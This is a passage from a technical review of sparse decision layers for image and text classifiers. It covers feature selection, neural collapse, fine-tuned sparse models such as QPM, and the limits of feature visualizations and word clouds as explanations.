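On Places-10, the ten features with the largest weights in the dense layer are slightly more accurate on their own than the whole layer, but the remaining features still reach 81.20% accuracy. High accuracy from the top features therefore doesn't show that the layer depends only on them, because it can reach the same answer from many combinations of features and its largest weights identify just one.

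Even a sparse layer can need more than ten features. The adversarially trained ImageNet network reaches 45.82% accuracy with its top ten features, compared with 59.99% when it uses all the features in its sparse layer. This gap is unsurprising if the layer uses about 39 features per class.

The test is less reliable for the toxicity classifiers. Toxic-BERT's dense layer for obscene comments scores 50.03% with only its five heaviest features, 50.00% with only the other 763, and 80.41% with all of them. The 763 features probably do contain information about obscenity, but deleting weights shifted every comment's score in the same direction. That would put all the comments on one side of the threshold, which gives exactly 50% in a balanced test. Adjusting the bias after deleting weights would make the comparison fairer, but Wong and colleagues do not mention doing so.

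Ranking features by weight can also put a dense layer at a disadvantage. Its features have different scales, unlike the standardized features glm-saga works on, so a feature that barely varies can rank highly despite having little effect on the score.

### Neural collapse

Training with class labels may explain why so few features can do the work of 2,048. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets. They continued long after the networks had classified practically every training image correctly. The features and the decision layer approached a simple arrangement, which they named neural collapse:

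1. All training images of a class have nearly the same feature vector, equal to the class average.
2. Once the overall average is subtracted, the class averages are equally long and as far apart in angle as possible. For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1). With 1,000 classes this is about −0.001, almost a right angle.
3. The weights for each class are proportional to its centred class average.
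4. The decision layer picks the class whose average is nearest to the image's feature vector.

A sparse layer benefits when features vary little within a class. A dense layer can add up many noisy features so that their errors cancel, but this matters less when there is little noise. Suppose that two classes differ by 1 on every feature, and that images of the same class vary independently on each feature with a standard deviation of 1. A layer that adds up five features and draws the boundary halfway between the classes misclassifies about 13% of images. With 100 features, it misclassifies fewer than one in a million. If the standard deviation falls to 0.2, a layer with only five features also misclassifies fewer than one in a million.

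Neural collapse does not guarantee that a few features will be enough for each class, because its definition allows the class averages to be rotated together. In one orientation, each class has its own feature. A sparse layer then needs only one feature per class, but that feature just detects the class and doesn't help a person understand the decision. In other orientations, each class average is spread over many features, and so are the dense layer's weights. A sparse layer may still work in these cases. For example, if each class is either high or low on each of ten features, there are 1,024 possible patterns, enough to give each of 1,000 classes its own.

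It is uncertain how far this applies to the networks in the tables above. Papyan and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks on 600 images per class, without data augmentation, until training accuracy passed 99.6%. Those networks reached test accuracies between 50% and 65%, well below an ordinary ResNet-50. But as *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out, collapse is a matter of degree and begins before the training error reaches zero. An ordinary ResNet-50 could therefore be partly collapsed.

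Norrenbrock and colleagues' results fit this account. They trained their bird extractor for 150 epochs on only about 30 images per species, conditions that favour collapse, and it lost less accuracy than the ImageNet network. But they did not measure collapse, and the datasets differ in other ways. A better test would be to fit sparse layers to the same network at several stages of training and check whether the accuracy lost to sparsity falls as the variation within classes does.

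Collapse on the training images may also fail to carry over to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) documents this for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and reports several settings where more collapse in training accompanied worse test performance. When collapse doesn't carry over, the features of new images still vary within each class, and a dense layer can still gain by averaging over many of them. Accuracy on the extractor's training images could therefore overstate how accurate a sparse layer is on new images.

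### Features learned without class labels

DINOv2, an image network from Meta, learns from unlabelled images, and CLIP, from OpenAI, learns to match images with their captions. Neither is trained on class labels, which draw the images of a class together, and Papyan and colleagues tested only networks trained on such labels. Images of the same class may still cluster to some degree because they look alike or have similar captions, but neural collapse gives no reason to expect that a handful of these features will separate 1,000 classes.

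The obvious test is to fit a sparse layer to the raw features with glm-saga and compare it with a dense layer. A limited search found no results from this test published in 2025 or 2026 for DINO or CLIP features.

The closest result is in *DINO-QPM*, which keeps DINOv2 frozen. On CUB-2011, a dense layer on DINOv2's 768 summary features reached 87.9% accuracy, and a model with five features per class reached 88.3%. On Stanford Cars, the figures were 91.7% and 94.0%. However, the sparse model also has a small trained network that turns the frozen features into new ones before the decision layer, so the comparison does not show how much accuracy a sparse layer loses on the original features.

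An experiment with that small network suggests that sparsity could reduce accuracy substantially when the features are frozen. Adding layers to the network greatly improved accuracy when the decision layer was sparse, but made no measurable difference when it was dense. DINOv2's features apparently contain the information needed to tell bird species apart, but in a form that a sparse layer can't use directly, as one would expect without collapse. The evidence is indirect, since the weights in this model can only be zero or one, and an elastic-net layer with graded weights might do better.

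*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) scored how well single features capture a broad category that includes several classes. None of the 61,440 original features across DINOv2's layers scored above 0.75. Of 491,520 features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a feature vector as a combination of a few learned dictionary entries, 593 did. This is a further hint that a sparse layer on the original features has few to choose from that match such a category. The study also measured accuracy at different levels of sparsity, but it varied the sparsity of the autoencoder's features, not of the weights for each class.

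### What average accuracy can hide

Wong and colleagues report average accuracy on each test set. They do not report accuracy by class or subgroup, accuracy on shifted data, or the calibration of the predicted probabilities. Any of these could get worse with little effect on the average.

The 1.79-point loss on ImageNet could mean that accuracy fell slightly on every class, or that it fell from 74% to zero on 24 of the 1,000 classes and stayed the same on the rest.

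Rare classes are especially at risk, because the penalty at which a class's first feature enters the path depends on the class's share of the training images. If one class has a tenth as many images as another, and its best feature stands out just as strongly, its first feature enters at a tenth of the penalty, about 33 steps later on a path of 100. A layer chosen before that point has no features for the rare class. ImageNet's classes are similar in size, so ImageNet results provide little evidence about this problem.

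A small subgroup can suffer in the same way. If 5% of comments mention a religion and the error rate on them rises from 10% to 30%, overall accuracy falls by only one point, which the selection rule would allow. This is a real risk for toxicity classifiers, since Wong and colleagues found that adding a mention of Christianity changed Debiased-BERT's output more with a sparse layer than with its dense one.

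Sparsity could help or hurt when the data change. A layer that drops a spurious feature no longer depends on it, but a sparse layer also has fewer features to fall back on if one of its main features stops working. In the top-k test, which is an extreme case, removing each layer's ten heaviest features reduced the sparse ImageNet layer's accuracy far more than the dense one's. Real changes in the data rarely disable all ten at once, so measuring accuracy on shifted images would be more informative.

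A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The elastic net shrinks the weights, which tends to bring the scores closer together and lower the network's confidence. With two classes, halving every weight and bias turns a probability of 98% into 88% without changing any prediction, so accuracy stays the same. This could correct an overconfident network or make a well-calibrated one underconfident. An engineer can undo uniform shrinkage by multiplying all scores by one constant, chosen on held-out data. However, the L1 penalty shrinks small weights proportionally more than large ones, so a single constant may not fully restore calibration.

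## Training the features to fit a sparse layer

With a frozen extractor, limiting an ImageNet decision layer to five features per class lowers accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Training the extractor further while holding the sparse layer fixed can recover most of that loss, because the features adapt to the classes that use them. But the features can also adapt by turning into class detectors, in which case the layer is accurate but its short feature lists don't explain its decisions.

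### Class detectors

If an extractor had one detector for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the sparse layer would need only one weight per class, and the classifier could be highly accurate. But the model would distinguish a Doberman from a Rottweiler entirely inside the extractor, where nobody can read the computation.

A sparse layer fitted to an ordinary network can end up using about one feature per class. PyTorch offers two sets of trained weights for ResNet-50, V1 and V2, and *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) fitted sparse layers to the features from both with glm-saga. The V1 features gave 58% accuracy with 4.7 features per class, and the V2 features gave 66% with 1.1. V2's sparse layer is more accurate and uses fewer features, but a typical class in it depends on a single feature. Even in V2's dense layer, one feature out of 2,048 supplied on average 44% of the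 contributions to the predicted class, compared with 3% in V1. *Q-SENN* therefore uses V1 in its experiments.

A limit on features per class does not prevent features from becoming detectors for single classes. *QPM* counted the features in a glm-saga layer with five per class for 200 bird species. The layer's roughly 1,000 weights were spread over 809 features, so each feature was used for 1.2 species on average. Those features were frozen and still responded to many other birds. If an engineer trained the extractor to fit that layer, though, most features would be used for only one species, and detecting that species would be the most direct way for a feature to help classify it.

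A second limit, which sets the total number of features well below the number of classes, discourages features that detect only one class. With 50 features in total and five for each of 200 species, each feature is used for 20 species on average, and one that detected a single species would not help identify the other 19. A few of the 50 could still be single-species detectors, because 20 is only an average and a layer with graded weights can give a feature a large weight for one species and tiny weights for the rest.

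### The SLDD-Model

Norrenbrock and colleagues introduced both limits in *Take 5* with the SLDD-Model, short for "sparse low-dimensional decision". They build it in four stages:

1. Train the whole network with an added "feature diversity loss".
2. Select 50 of the 2,048 features, one at a time, with the group version of glm-saga.
3. Fit a sparse layer to these 50 and trim it to an average of five features per class.
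4. Fix this layer and train the extractor for another 40 epochs.

In the last stage, training can no longer add features to a class. If photographs of a cardinal get too low a score for the cardinal class, training can only change the activations of the features that class already uses. Raising one of these activations also raises the score of every other class with a positive weight on that feature. A feature therefore works best if it responds to something that its classes share and other classes lack.

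The diversity loss exists because five features that respond to the same patch of an image tell the layer less than five that respond to different patches. Before the network averages a feature's map, a softmax turns the grid of values into shares that add up to 1. The loss scales these shares by the feature's activation f, relative to the strongest feature, and by its weight w for the predicted class, relative to the length of that class's weight vector. At each position it keeps only the largest value among all features, and then it adds up the positions:

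L_div = − Σ_positions max_features [ share · (f / f_max) · (|w| / ‖w‖) ]

Suppose a class depends on two equally active features with equal weights, so that each has a scaling factor of about 0.7. The sum is 0.7 if both respond only in the same cell of the grid, and 1.4 if they respond in different cells, which gives a lower loss. Because of the scaling, a feature missing from the image contributes almost nothing, so the loss does not push it to respond to an arbitrary patch of background. For ResNet-50, Norrenbrock and colleagues multiply this loss by 0.196 and add it to the cross-entropy.

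On CUB-2011, the diversity loss raised the 50-feature model's accuracy from 79.5% to 81.7% before fine-tuning, but only from 83.4% to 84.0% after it. It also raised diversity@5, which measures how far a class's five most heavily weighted features occupy different positions, from 46.5% to 72.6%. A rise was expected, because diversity@5 has almost the same formula as the loss. The measure also depends on the scale of the feature maps. *QPM* reports that a rival model with very localized features scored 20.5%, barely above the minimum of 20%, but 99.1% on a rescaled version of the measure.

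The next table shows what fine-tuning recovers. All the sparse layers have an average of at most five features per class.

| Dataset | Dense (%) | All features available, before (%) | All features available, after (%) | 50 features, before (%) | 50 features, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-2011 | 86.6 | 84.0 | 86.5 | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 91.4 | 90.7 | 91.1 | 89.8 | 90.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 93.6 | 92.1 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
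| NABirds | 84.4 | 81.0 | 84.0 | 79.8 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 62.2 | 76.7 | 44.8 | 72.8 |

On ImageNet, fine-tuning added 28 points to the 50-feature model. With all features available, the sparse model outperformed the dense one, but it had trained for 40 extra epochs, while the pretrained dense network received no further training. A dense network with the same extra training would be a fairer baseline.

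The limit of 50 features lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on ImageNet and 2.5 on CUB-2011. The limit probably removed some class detection, since Norrenbrock and colleagues report that their models without it still had many class-specific features. Sharing features can also make training more stable. When they fine-tuned a DenseNet-121 on NABirds with all features available, average accuracy fell from 72.8% to 64.6%, with a standard deviation of nearly 23 points between runs. With 50 features, average accuracy rose from 71.0% to 80.5%.

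### Equal weights and learned parts

When weights can take any value, a feature shared by many classes can still act mainly as a detector for one of them. For example, a feature with a weight of 2.0 for one species and 0.2 for nineteen others raises the first species' score ten times as much as each of the others. *Q-SENN* prevents this by allowing only three weights: a constant α, its negative and zero. It starts from the least penalized layer on the glm-saga path, keeps only the largest weights, an average of five per class, and sets each to their average magnitude while keeping its sign. It then fine-tunes the feature extractor. The whole cycle runs four times.

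With equal weights, a more active feature raises the scores of all its positively weighted classes by the same amount. On CUB-2011, the strongest feature's share of a decision fell from 46.9% in the SLDD-Model to 30.0%; it would be 20% if five features contributed equally. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 72.7% to 74.3%.

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) also trains the features together with a sparse layer, but its features are prototypes, which are learned image parts, and it sets no tight limit on their total number. A softmax across the prototypes pushes each cell of the grid towards a single prototype. The decision layer has no negative weights, so it works like a scoring sheet that adds up evidence. Before training on class labels, the network learns to assign the same prototype to two altered versions of the same patch, which should tie each prototype to one visible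 appearance.

Their reason for this step is also an objection to limiting the number of features. In their toy problem, cartoon pictures belong to a class if they contain a sun or a dog. A network trained only on class labels can merge the sun and the dog into one prototype, and they think this is especially likely when training favours few prototypes. A limit of 50 features creates plenty of pressure to merge.

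PIP-Net has the opposite weakness. In *QPM*'s comparison, it used 731 prototypes for 200 bird species, and some prototypes had 99% of their activation on one class. Allowing many features tends to produce detectors for single classes, and allowing few tends to produce features with several unrelated meanings, so the number of features alone cannot rule out both problems.

### The quadratic program in QPM

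Glm-saga chooses features and weights by small local steps. *QPM*, short for "Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model", instead selects the features and assigns them to classes in a single optimization problem, in which every variable is 0 or 1. The variable s_d is 1 if the program selects feature d, and w_cd is 1 if it assigns feature d to class c. The program maximizes

Σ a_cd · w_cd · s_d − Σ r_de · s_d · s_e + Σ b_d · s_d

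In the first sum, a_cd is the correlation, over the training images, between the activation of feature d and membership of class c. The sum is large if classes receive features that tend to be active on their images. The second sum penalizes near-duplicate features, because r_de is high if features d and e correlate with the same classes (the program ignores low values of r_de). The last sum gives a small bonus to features whose activity is concentrated in one part of the image. An engineer can replace this bonus with a different preference, such as for features that respond near the centre of the image.

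The solution has to satisfy three constraints:

- the program selects exactly 50 features
- each class gets exactly five of them
- no two classes get the same five

The last constraint is easy to meet, because 50 features allow 2,118,760 different sets of five. Even 13 features would allow 1,287, enough for all of ImageNet's classes.

For ImageNet, the program has about two million variables. The solver begins with a limit on the total number of assignments and adds the rules for individual classes only where a solution breaks them. This takes less than four hours for the bird and car datasets and about 11 hours for ImageNet. The result, which the paper calls optimal, is optimal only for the simplified problem. When the researchers spent three days on the full problem for CUB-2011, the objective improved by 0.5% and accuracy fell by 0.1 points. More exact optimization seems to offer little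 benefit, because the correlations describe the features before fine-tuning changes them.

After 40 epochs of fine-tuning with the assignment fixed, each class's score is simply the sum of five activations, with no weights or bias to take into account. This makes classes easy to compare. In one ImageNet model, the Rottweiler and the Doberman share four features and differ only in a feature for the head. The shared features cancel, and the margin between the two scores is

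s_Rottweiler − s_Doberman = f_Rottweiler head − f_Doberman head

An engineer can predict from this that the model will confuse the two breeds when the head is hidden, and the researchers show photographs in which it does.

This comparison depends on every class having the same number of features. Otherwise a class with eight features could reach a higher total than one with three, and the layer would need a bias to compensate. The researchers tested a version in which the number of features varied, with an average of five per class and a bias for classes that had fewer. It scored 84.3% on CUB-2011, compared with 85.1% for the standard model. On Stanford Cars the gap was 0.2 points, which is within the variation between runs. The binary layer also cannot count a feature as evidence against a class. If every bird species but one had a black beak, the layer might have to assign "black beak"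 to all the others.

Few pairs of classes differ in only one feature. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) report in *CHiQPM* that 0.13% do for CUB-2011, or about 26 of the 19,900 possible pairs. Their model adds a constraint to the program that makes the most similar classes share all but one of their features. They can set it so that each class has one such neighbour on average. Setting it higher risks making less similar classes share features, which would make those features less reliable.

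CHiQPM can also return a set of classes when its prediction is uncertain. It sorts the predicted class's features from most to least active and finds the other classes whose features begin in the same order. If the plumage of a black bird is clear but its eye colour is not, the model can return several classes of black bird instead of one. Calibration on held-out images determines how far down the list the model goes, so that the set contains the right class at a chosen average rate. Norrenbrock and colleagues report that CHiQPM keeps 99% of the accuracy of comparable black-box models and more than halves the remaining gap on ImageNet.

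### Measuring generality and contrast

Fixing the assignment does not guarantee general features, so *QPM* measures generality separately. The results below are for a ResNet-50 on CUB-2011 with smaller, cropped photographs, so the SLDD-Model's accuracy differs from the accuracy given above.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Features in total | Class-Independence (%) | Contrastiveness (%) | Structural Grounding (%) |
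|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 86.6 | 2,048 | 98.0 | 74.4 | 34.0 |
| glm-saga, five per class | 78.0 | 809 | 97.8 | 74.0 | 2.5 |
| PIP-Net | 82.0 | 731 | 75.6 | 99.5 | 6.7 |
| SLDD-Model | 84.5 | 50 | 96.2 | 87.2 | 29.2 |
| Q-SENN | 84.7 | 50 | 95.5 | 93.0 | 23.4 |
| QPM | 85.1 | 50 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 47.9 |

On ImageNet, QPM reached 74.2% accuracy, practically the same as Q-SENN's 74.3% and above the SLDD-Model's 72.7%.

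Class-Independence is the share of a feature's total activation that falls outside its strongest class, averaged over the features. A perfect class detector scores zero. A feature can score high even if it strongly favours one class, because weak responses add up over many classes. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one species and 1 on each of the other 199. The favoured species accounts for 10/209 of the total, so the feature scores 95%, about as much as the average Q-SENN feature. The measure identifies PIP-Net's class detectors but does not separate the other models well.

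Contrastiveness measures whether a feature is clearly either on or off. It fits two bell curves to the feature's activations over all images and measures how little they overlap. QPM's features score well, but PIP-Net's score even higher because they act as class detectors, which are also clearly on or off. A good feature therefore has to score highly on both measures. On ImageNet, QPM's contrastiveness was 89.3%, below the SLDD-Model's 93.4%.

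Structural Grounding measures how well the layer matches human judgement of which classes are similar. People have labelled the birds in CUB-2011 with attributes such as eye colour. For the 25 pairs of species with the most similar labels, the metric measures how similar the model's class descriptions are, relative to the labels. QPM clearly leads on CUB-2011. On ImageNet, the SLDD-Model scored 36.9% and QPM 34.5%, but ImageNet has no such labels, so the researchers had to use the similarity of class names according to CLIP. By that measure, "hog" and "tank" are more similar than "Rottweiler" and "Doberman".

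None of these measures would detect a feature that responds to both the sun and the dog in the cartoon example, because such a feature could still be clearly on or off and active for many classes. QPM learns such features. One model distinguishes the bronzed cowbird from the shiny cowbird using a feature that appears to respond to the bronzed cowbird's red eye. Among photographs of these two species, the feature's activation was higher by almost four times its mean when people had marked a red eye. Across all 200 species, it was far less sensitive to red eyes because it also responded to other things in less similar birds.

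The paper suggests that QPM's features may have one meaning among similar classes and several across the whole dataset. It offers the plausible explanation that a stray activation on an unrelated class adds little to the training loss unless that class already has nearly the highest score. The only evidence so far is this one feature, and Norrenbrock and colleagues later developed *MonoQPM* to split such features. If the suggestion is right, an engineer could trust the name "red eye" when comparing the two cowbirds but not when reading the description of a crow.

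### Why five features?

The later models keep the target of five features per class. Their papers still justify it by citing Miller's 1956 article, although Miller did not study how many factors people can follow in a decision shown on a screen.

Miller's account of memory makes a fixed number of features even harder to justify. He counted in "chunks", familiar units of any size, so a known word is one chunk however many letters it has. By that reasoning, "red eye" is one chunk, while a feature that means a red eye in one bird and something else in another is several. Twenty familiar features that fall into obvious groups could be easier to follow than five with mixed meanings. The article supports a general preference for short lists but not a limit of five.

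It is also unclear what the limit should apply to. In the SLDD-Model and Q-SENN, five is an average, and the number varies widely between classes. Only QPM and its successors give every class the same number. Even then, an engineer who wants to know why the model chose one class over another may have to consider ten features, five for each class. If the classes share four features, only the two they don't share matter. Limiting the number of features on which two similar classes differ seems better than limiting the number each class uses, and CHiQPM's extra constraint is a step toward that.

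Accuracy is a better reason to use five features per class. When Norrenbrock and colleagues varied the number of features per class in fine-tuned models, accuracy hardly changed until they went below five. *MonoQPM* likewise reports no significant gain from allowing QPM more than five. Five is therefore about the fewest that these datasets allow without a real loss of accuracy, at least after fine-tuning. With frozen features, the same limit lowers accuracy much more, so an engineer who wants to keep the extractor unchanged has good reason to accept longer lists. Finding out how many features people can follow requires experiments with people, which *Q-SENN* names as future work.

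### A different classifier

Fine-tuning changes the features themselves, which produces a new model. A sparse layer on frozen features differs from the dense layer it replaces, but both use the same features, so an engineer who learns what a feature responds to has learned something about the original network. After fine-tuning, a feature that responds to a red eye may have responded to something else before, and the new layer no longer describes the original network.

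An experiment in *Q-SENN* shows how large the difference can be. It uses TravelingBirds, a version of CUB-2011 with artificial backgrounds. Each species always appears in front of the same type of scene in the training images, but the scenes are random in the test images, so a network that relies on the background will classify the test images poorly.

| Model | CUB-2011 (%) | TravelingBirds (%) |
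|---|---|---|
| Dense | 86.7 | 39.4 |
| glm-saga, five per class, frozen features | 77.7 | 36.0 |
| SLDD-Model | 85.7 | 64.1 |
| Q-SENN | 85.9 | 67.3 |

The fine-tuned models depend much less on the background. Norrenbrock and colleagues attribute this to the small number of shared features, which leaves no room to store a separate background for every species. This is a clear improvement for anyone who plans to use the new model. But an engineer who examined Q-SENN to diagnose the dense network would badly underestimate the dense network's main fault, its reliance on the background. The layer on frozen features is the least accurate of the four, but it still has this fault, so the engineer could find it there.

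*DINO-QPM* is an intermediate case. It keeps the original DINOv2 features but trains a small network to compute new features from them, and the engineer reads the new ones.

Fine-tuning therefore suits engineers who can deploy the sparse model itself. The sparse layer then describes the classifier in use, though QPM loses about two points of accuracy on ImageNet. Fine-tuning also requires the training data and a lot of computing time. Fine-tuning QPM on ImageNet took 60 hours, on top of the 11 hours of optimization.

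## Describing a single feature, and how descriptions mislead

A sparse layer may show that a class depends on features 211, 840 and 1,976, but these numbers are only positions in a list, so an engineer still has to find out what each feature responds to. The usual tools describe a feature using the real or synthetic inputs that change its activation the most. Experiments with images and text show that such a description can look clear and still be wrong about the feature's behaviour on other inputs.

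### Four tools

The simplest way to describe a feature is to run a set of test images through the network, sort them by the feature's activation, and look at the images at the top. Wong and colleagues also look at the images at the bottom to see what gives the feature its most negative values.

Photographs of one class have many things in common, so the images that activate a feature most strongly are rarely enough to tell which of those things it responds to. If they all show snorkellers, the feature could respond to the mask, the tube or the water.

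LIME narrows this down to parts of an image. Its designers meant it to explain why a classifier gave one image a certain class probability. Wong and colleagues apply it to a feature by putting the feature's activation in place of the probability:

1. Take the image that activates the feature most strongly.
2. Divide it into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
3. Hide many different combinations of superpixels and record the feature's activation each time.
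4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the activation from which superpixels are visible.
5. Show the superpixels with the largest coefficients.

Suppose the activation is 3.0 for the whole snorkelling photograph, falls to about 1.0 when the water is missing, and hardly changes when the tube is missing. The water then gets a coefficient of about 2 and the tube one near zero. To save space, the paper's figures use only the strongest image for each feature, but the superpixels from that image were representative of those from lower-ranked images.

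Feature visualization creates an image starting from random noise rather than a photograph. An optimizer repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the feature's activation. With an ordinary network, this simple method tends to produce fine, repetitive patterns that mean nothing to people. For these networks, Wong and colleagues use a software library called Lucid, which penalizes rapid changes between neighbouring pixels and favours images that still activate the feature after small transformations.

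Even these improved images are often hard to read, so the paper's main figures come from adversarially trained networks. These networks learn to withstand deliberate distortions, so they cannot depend on the faint patterns, unnoticed by people, that ordinary networks may use. Simple optimization is then enough to produce recognizable pictures. For example, the features for the class "quill" seem to show a feather-like texture and a glass bottle in the background.

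The adversarially trained ResNet-50 produces these clearer pictures, but it is much less accurate than the standard one, and its sparse layer uses more features per class. The main figures therefore show feature visualization at its best, on a network that an engineer might reject for its low accuracy.

For text, Wong and colleagues build word clouds. LIME gives each word in a sentence a weight, which is positive if the word raises the feature's activation. They run LIME on every sentence in the validation set and average the weights of each word:

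average weight of a word = (1/K) Σ β

Here K is the number of times the word occurs, and β is its LIME weight at each occurrence. The 30 words with the highest averages form the cloud, and a second cloud can show the words that lower the activation most.

Averaging a word's weights across reviews loses the context. If "funny" has a weight of 0.6 in two reviews and −0.6 in a third that calls the film "not funny", its average is only 0.2. The published procedure also sets no minimum number of occurrences, so a rare word with one extreme weight can outrank a common word with a steady effect.

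Word clouds can still show a lot. In the film-review classifier, the three features with the largest weights for positive reviews in the sparse layer responded to positive words, but in the dense layer, the feature with the second-largest weight responded to negative words.

### What a visualization leaves open

A feature visualization is useful for debugging only if it reflects how the network processes real photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* on an unmodified Inception-V1, an older image network. They visualized units in its last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. A good visualization of "cat" should activate largely the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

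For each layer, they used rank correlation to measure how similarly the network responded to two inputs. They rescaled the result so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 on average and two of different classes scored 0. In the first two thirds of the layers, visualizations scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class. In those layers, the network's responses to a cat visualization and a cat photograph were about as dissimilar as its responses to a pizza photograph and a cat photograph.

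The gap continued past the earliest layers, where a low score would be harmless because they respond to edges and textures, into layers that respond to parts of objects. The scores rose only in the last third of the network. This is somewhat reassuring for deep features, which come from the end of the extractor. However, the image was optimized to produce a high activation at the end of the network, so some similarity there is expected even if earlier layers process the image differently.

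The difference between the two kinds of input also makes deception possible. Geirhos and colleagues built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualization shows a donut. It combines an existing feather unit and an existing donut unit with a small detector, e, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. In effect, the new unit computes

ReLU(donut − k·e) + ReLU(feather − k·(1 − e))

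where ReLU sets negative values to zero and k is a large constant. For a photograph, the donut term is zero and the unit follows the feather unit. During visualization, the feather term is zero and the optimizer draws a donut.

Doing this to the whole last layer lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Another method, which needs no detector, gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 almost the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy. Engineers have little reason to use such tricks on their own model, but an outside auditor cannot assume that a company's network is free of them.

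Visualization also has a theoretical limit. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, even knowing the exact inputs that give a feature its highest and lowest activations cannot guarantee a better prediction for a new image than the midpoint between those two values. It cannot even guarantee a correct answer about which extreme the activation is closer to. This is because, for any network, there is another with the same two extremes that behaves very differently on other inputs.

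The proof concerns guarantees, so it does not show that visualizations usually mislead. A trained network may be much more regular than the counterexamples. The paper recommends using visualizations to form a guess about a feature, not to confirm one, and looking at real examples alongside them.

### Patterns that change with the dataset

Real examples have a different weakness in that they depend on the collection they come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and took the 768 numbers that summarize each sentence in its final layer. These numbers are much like the features that a BERT classifier passes to its decision layer, although this BERT was not fine-tuned for a task.

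For one of these numbers, neuron 221, the sentences that activated it most had a different theme in each collection. Among questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with a date and reported a historical event. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking objects out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who saw only one collection would have given the neuron a confident and misleading name.

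To find out how common this is, two annotators judged whether sets of ten sentences each had a pattern. They did not know whether a set contained the strongest sentences or random ones.

| Ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern (%) | Annotators disagreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for one neuron | 25 | 80 | 8 |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82 | 18 |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14 | 38 |

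A random direction combines all 768 neuron values with random weights. The sentences that most strongly activated a random direction shared a pattern as often as those that most strongly activated a single neuron, so a clear pattern is poor evidence that a feature is a natural unit of meaning. Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the sentences farthest along a direction differ between collections.

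Some of a neuron's meaning carries over from one collection of text to another. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. In the novels, 27.0% of word-neuron pairs had such a trend, and 5.9% of all pairs had the same trend in the Wikipedia passages too. So about a fifth of the trends in the novels also held in the Wikipedia passages, roughly twice what would be expected by chance.

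A word cloud built from Wikipedia comments therefore shows only how a feature behaves on those comments. That may be enough to find a fault in a toxicity classifier for Wikipedia, but the feature may respond to something else on a forum where people write differently. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Their evidence comes from text, but the features that respond to both birds and cars suggest a similar risk for images, since someone who looked only at bird photographs would miss the response to cars.

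### Testing a description by prediction

A better test of a description is whether it predicts the feature's activation on inputs that weren't used to write it. Researchers had already automated this test for language models, and Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted it to images in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, where they applied it to the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders. It should also work for any other feature that has a value for each patch of an image.

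A captioning model describes every patch. A language model then reads the captions from five strongly activating images, along with each patch's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a description of the feature. Next, a language model receives that description and the captions from ten other images, five with strong activations and five chosen at random, and predicts each patch's activation. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

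A vague description should score poorly, even if it sounds convincing. But the test covers only strong and random examples from a single dataset, so "Questions about the meaning of songs" could score well for neuron 221 on Quora questions and fail on everything else. The score also depends on the captions, because the language model receives only the captions, not the image.

Chiaburu and colleagues checked their score in a user study and then compared it with standard measures for sparse autoencoders, such as how few dictionary entries are active at once. The standard measures did not correlate with one another or with the new score, which is a reason for caution about any single measure of interpretability. They did not compare it with the measures researchers use for sparse decision layers, such as how clearly a feature is on or off.

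### Polysemantic features and superposition

No short description can be right if a feature responds to several unrelated things. Such polysemantic features often go together with superposition, in which a network represents more patterns than it has features by giving each pattern its own combination of features. In the following example, four features represent six patterns:

| Pattern in the image | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ |
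|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Snow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wheel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fur | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each feature responds to three unrelated patterns, yet a dense layer can still detect a beak. With the weights 1, 1, −1 and −1, a beak scores 2, sky scores −2, and each of the other patterns scores 0. The drawback, known as interference, is that a picture with a beak and sky produces the same activations (1, 1, 1 and 1) as a picture with snow and grass, so no decision layer can distinguish the two. This does little harm if such combinations are rare.

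Making the layer sparse does not solve the problem, because fitting a layer to frozen features changes only the weights. In the example, f₁ responds to beaks, snow and wheels whatever its weight. If the layer can use only f₁, it gives all three the same score. The dense layer's negative weights on f₃ and f₄ cancelled the effect of snow and wheels, but the sparse layer drops those features. Using fewer features can therefore make the prediction more sensitive to the other things a feature responds to.

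The elastic net can help in a more limited way, by selecting features that happen to be cleaner for a given class. The word clouds for film reviews suggest that it sometimes does. But it can only select from features the network already has.

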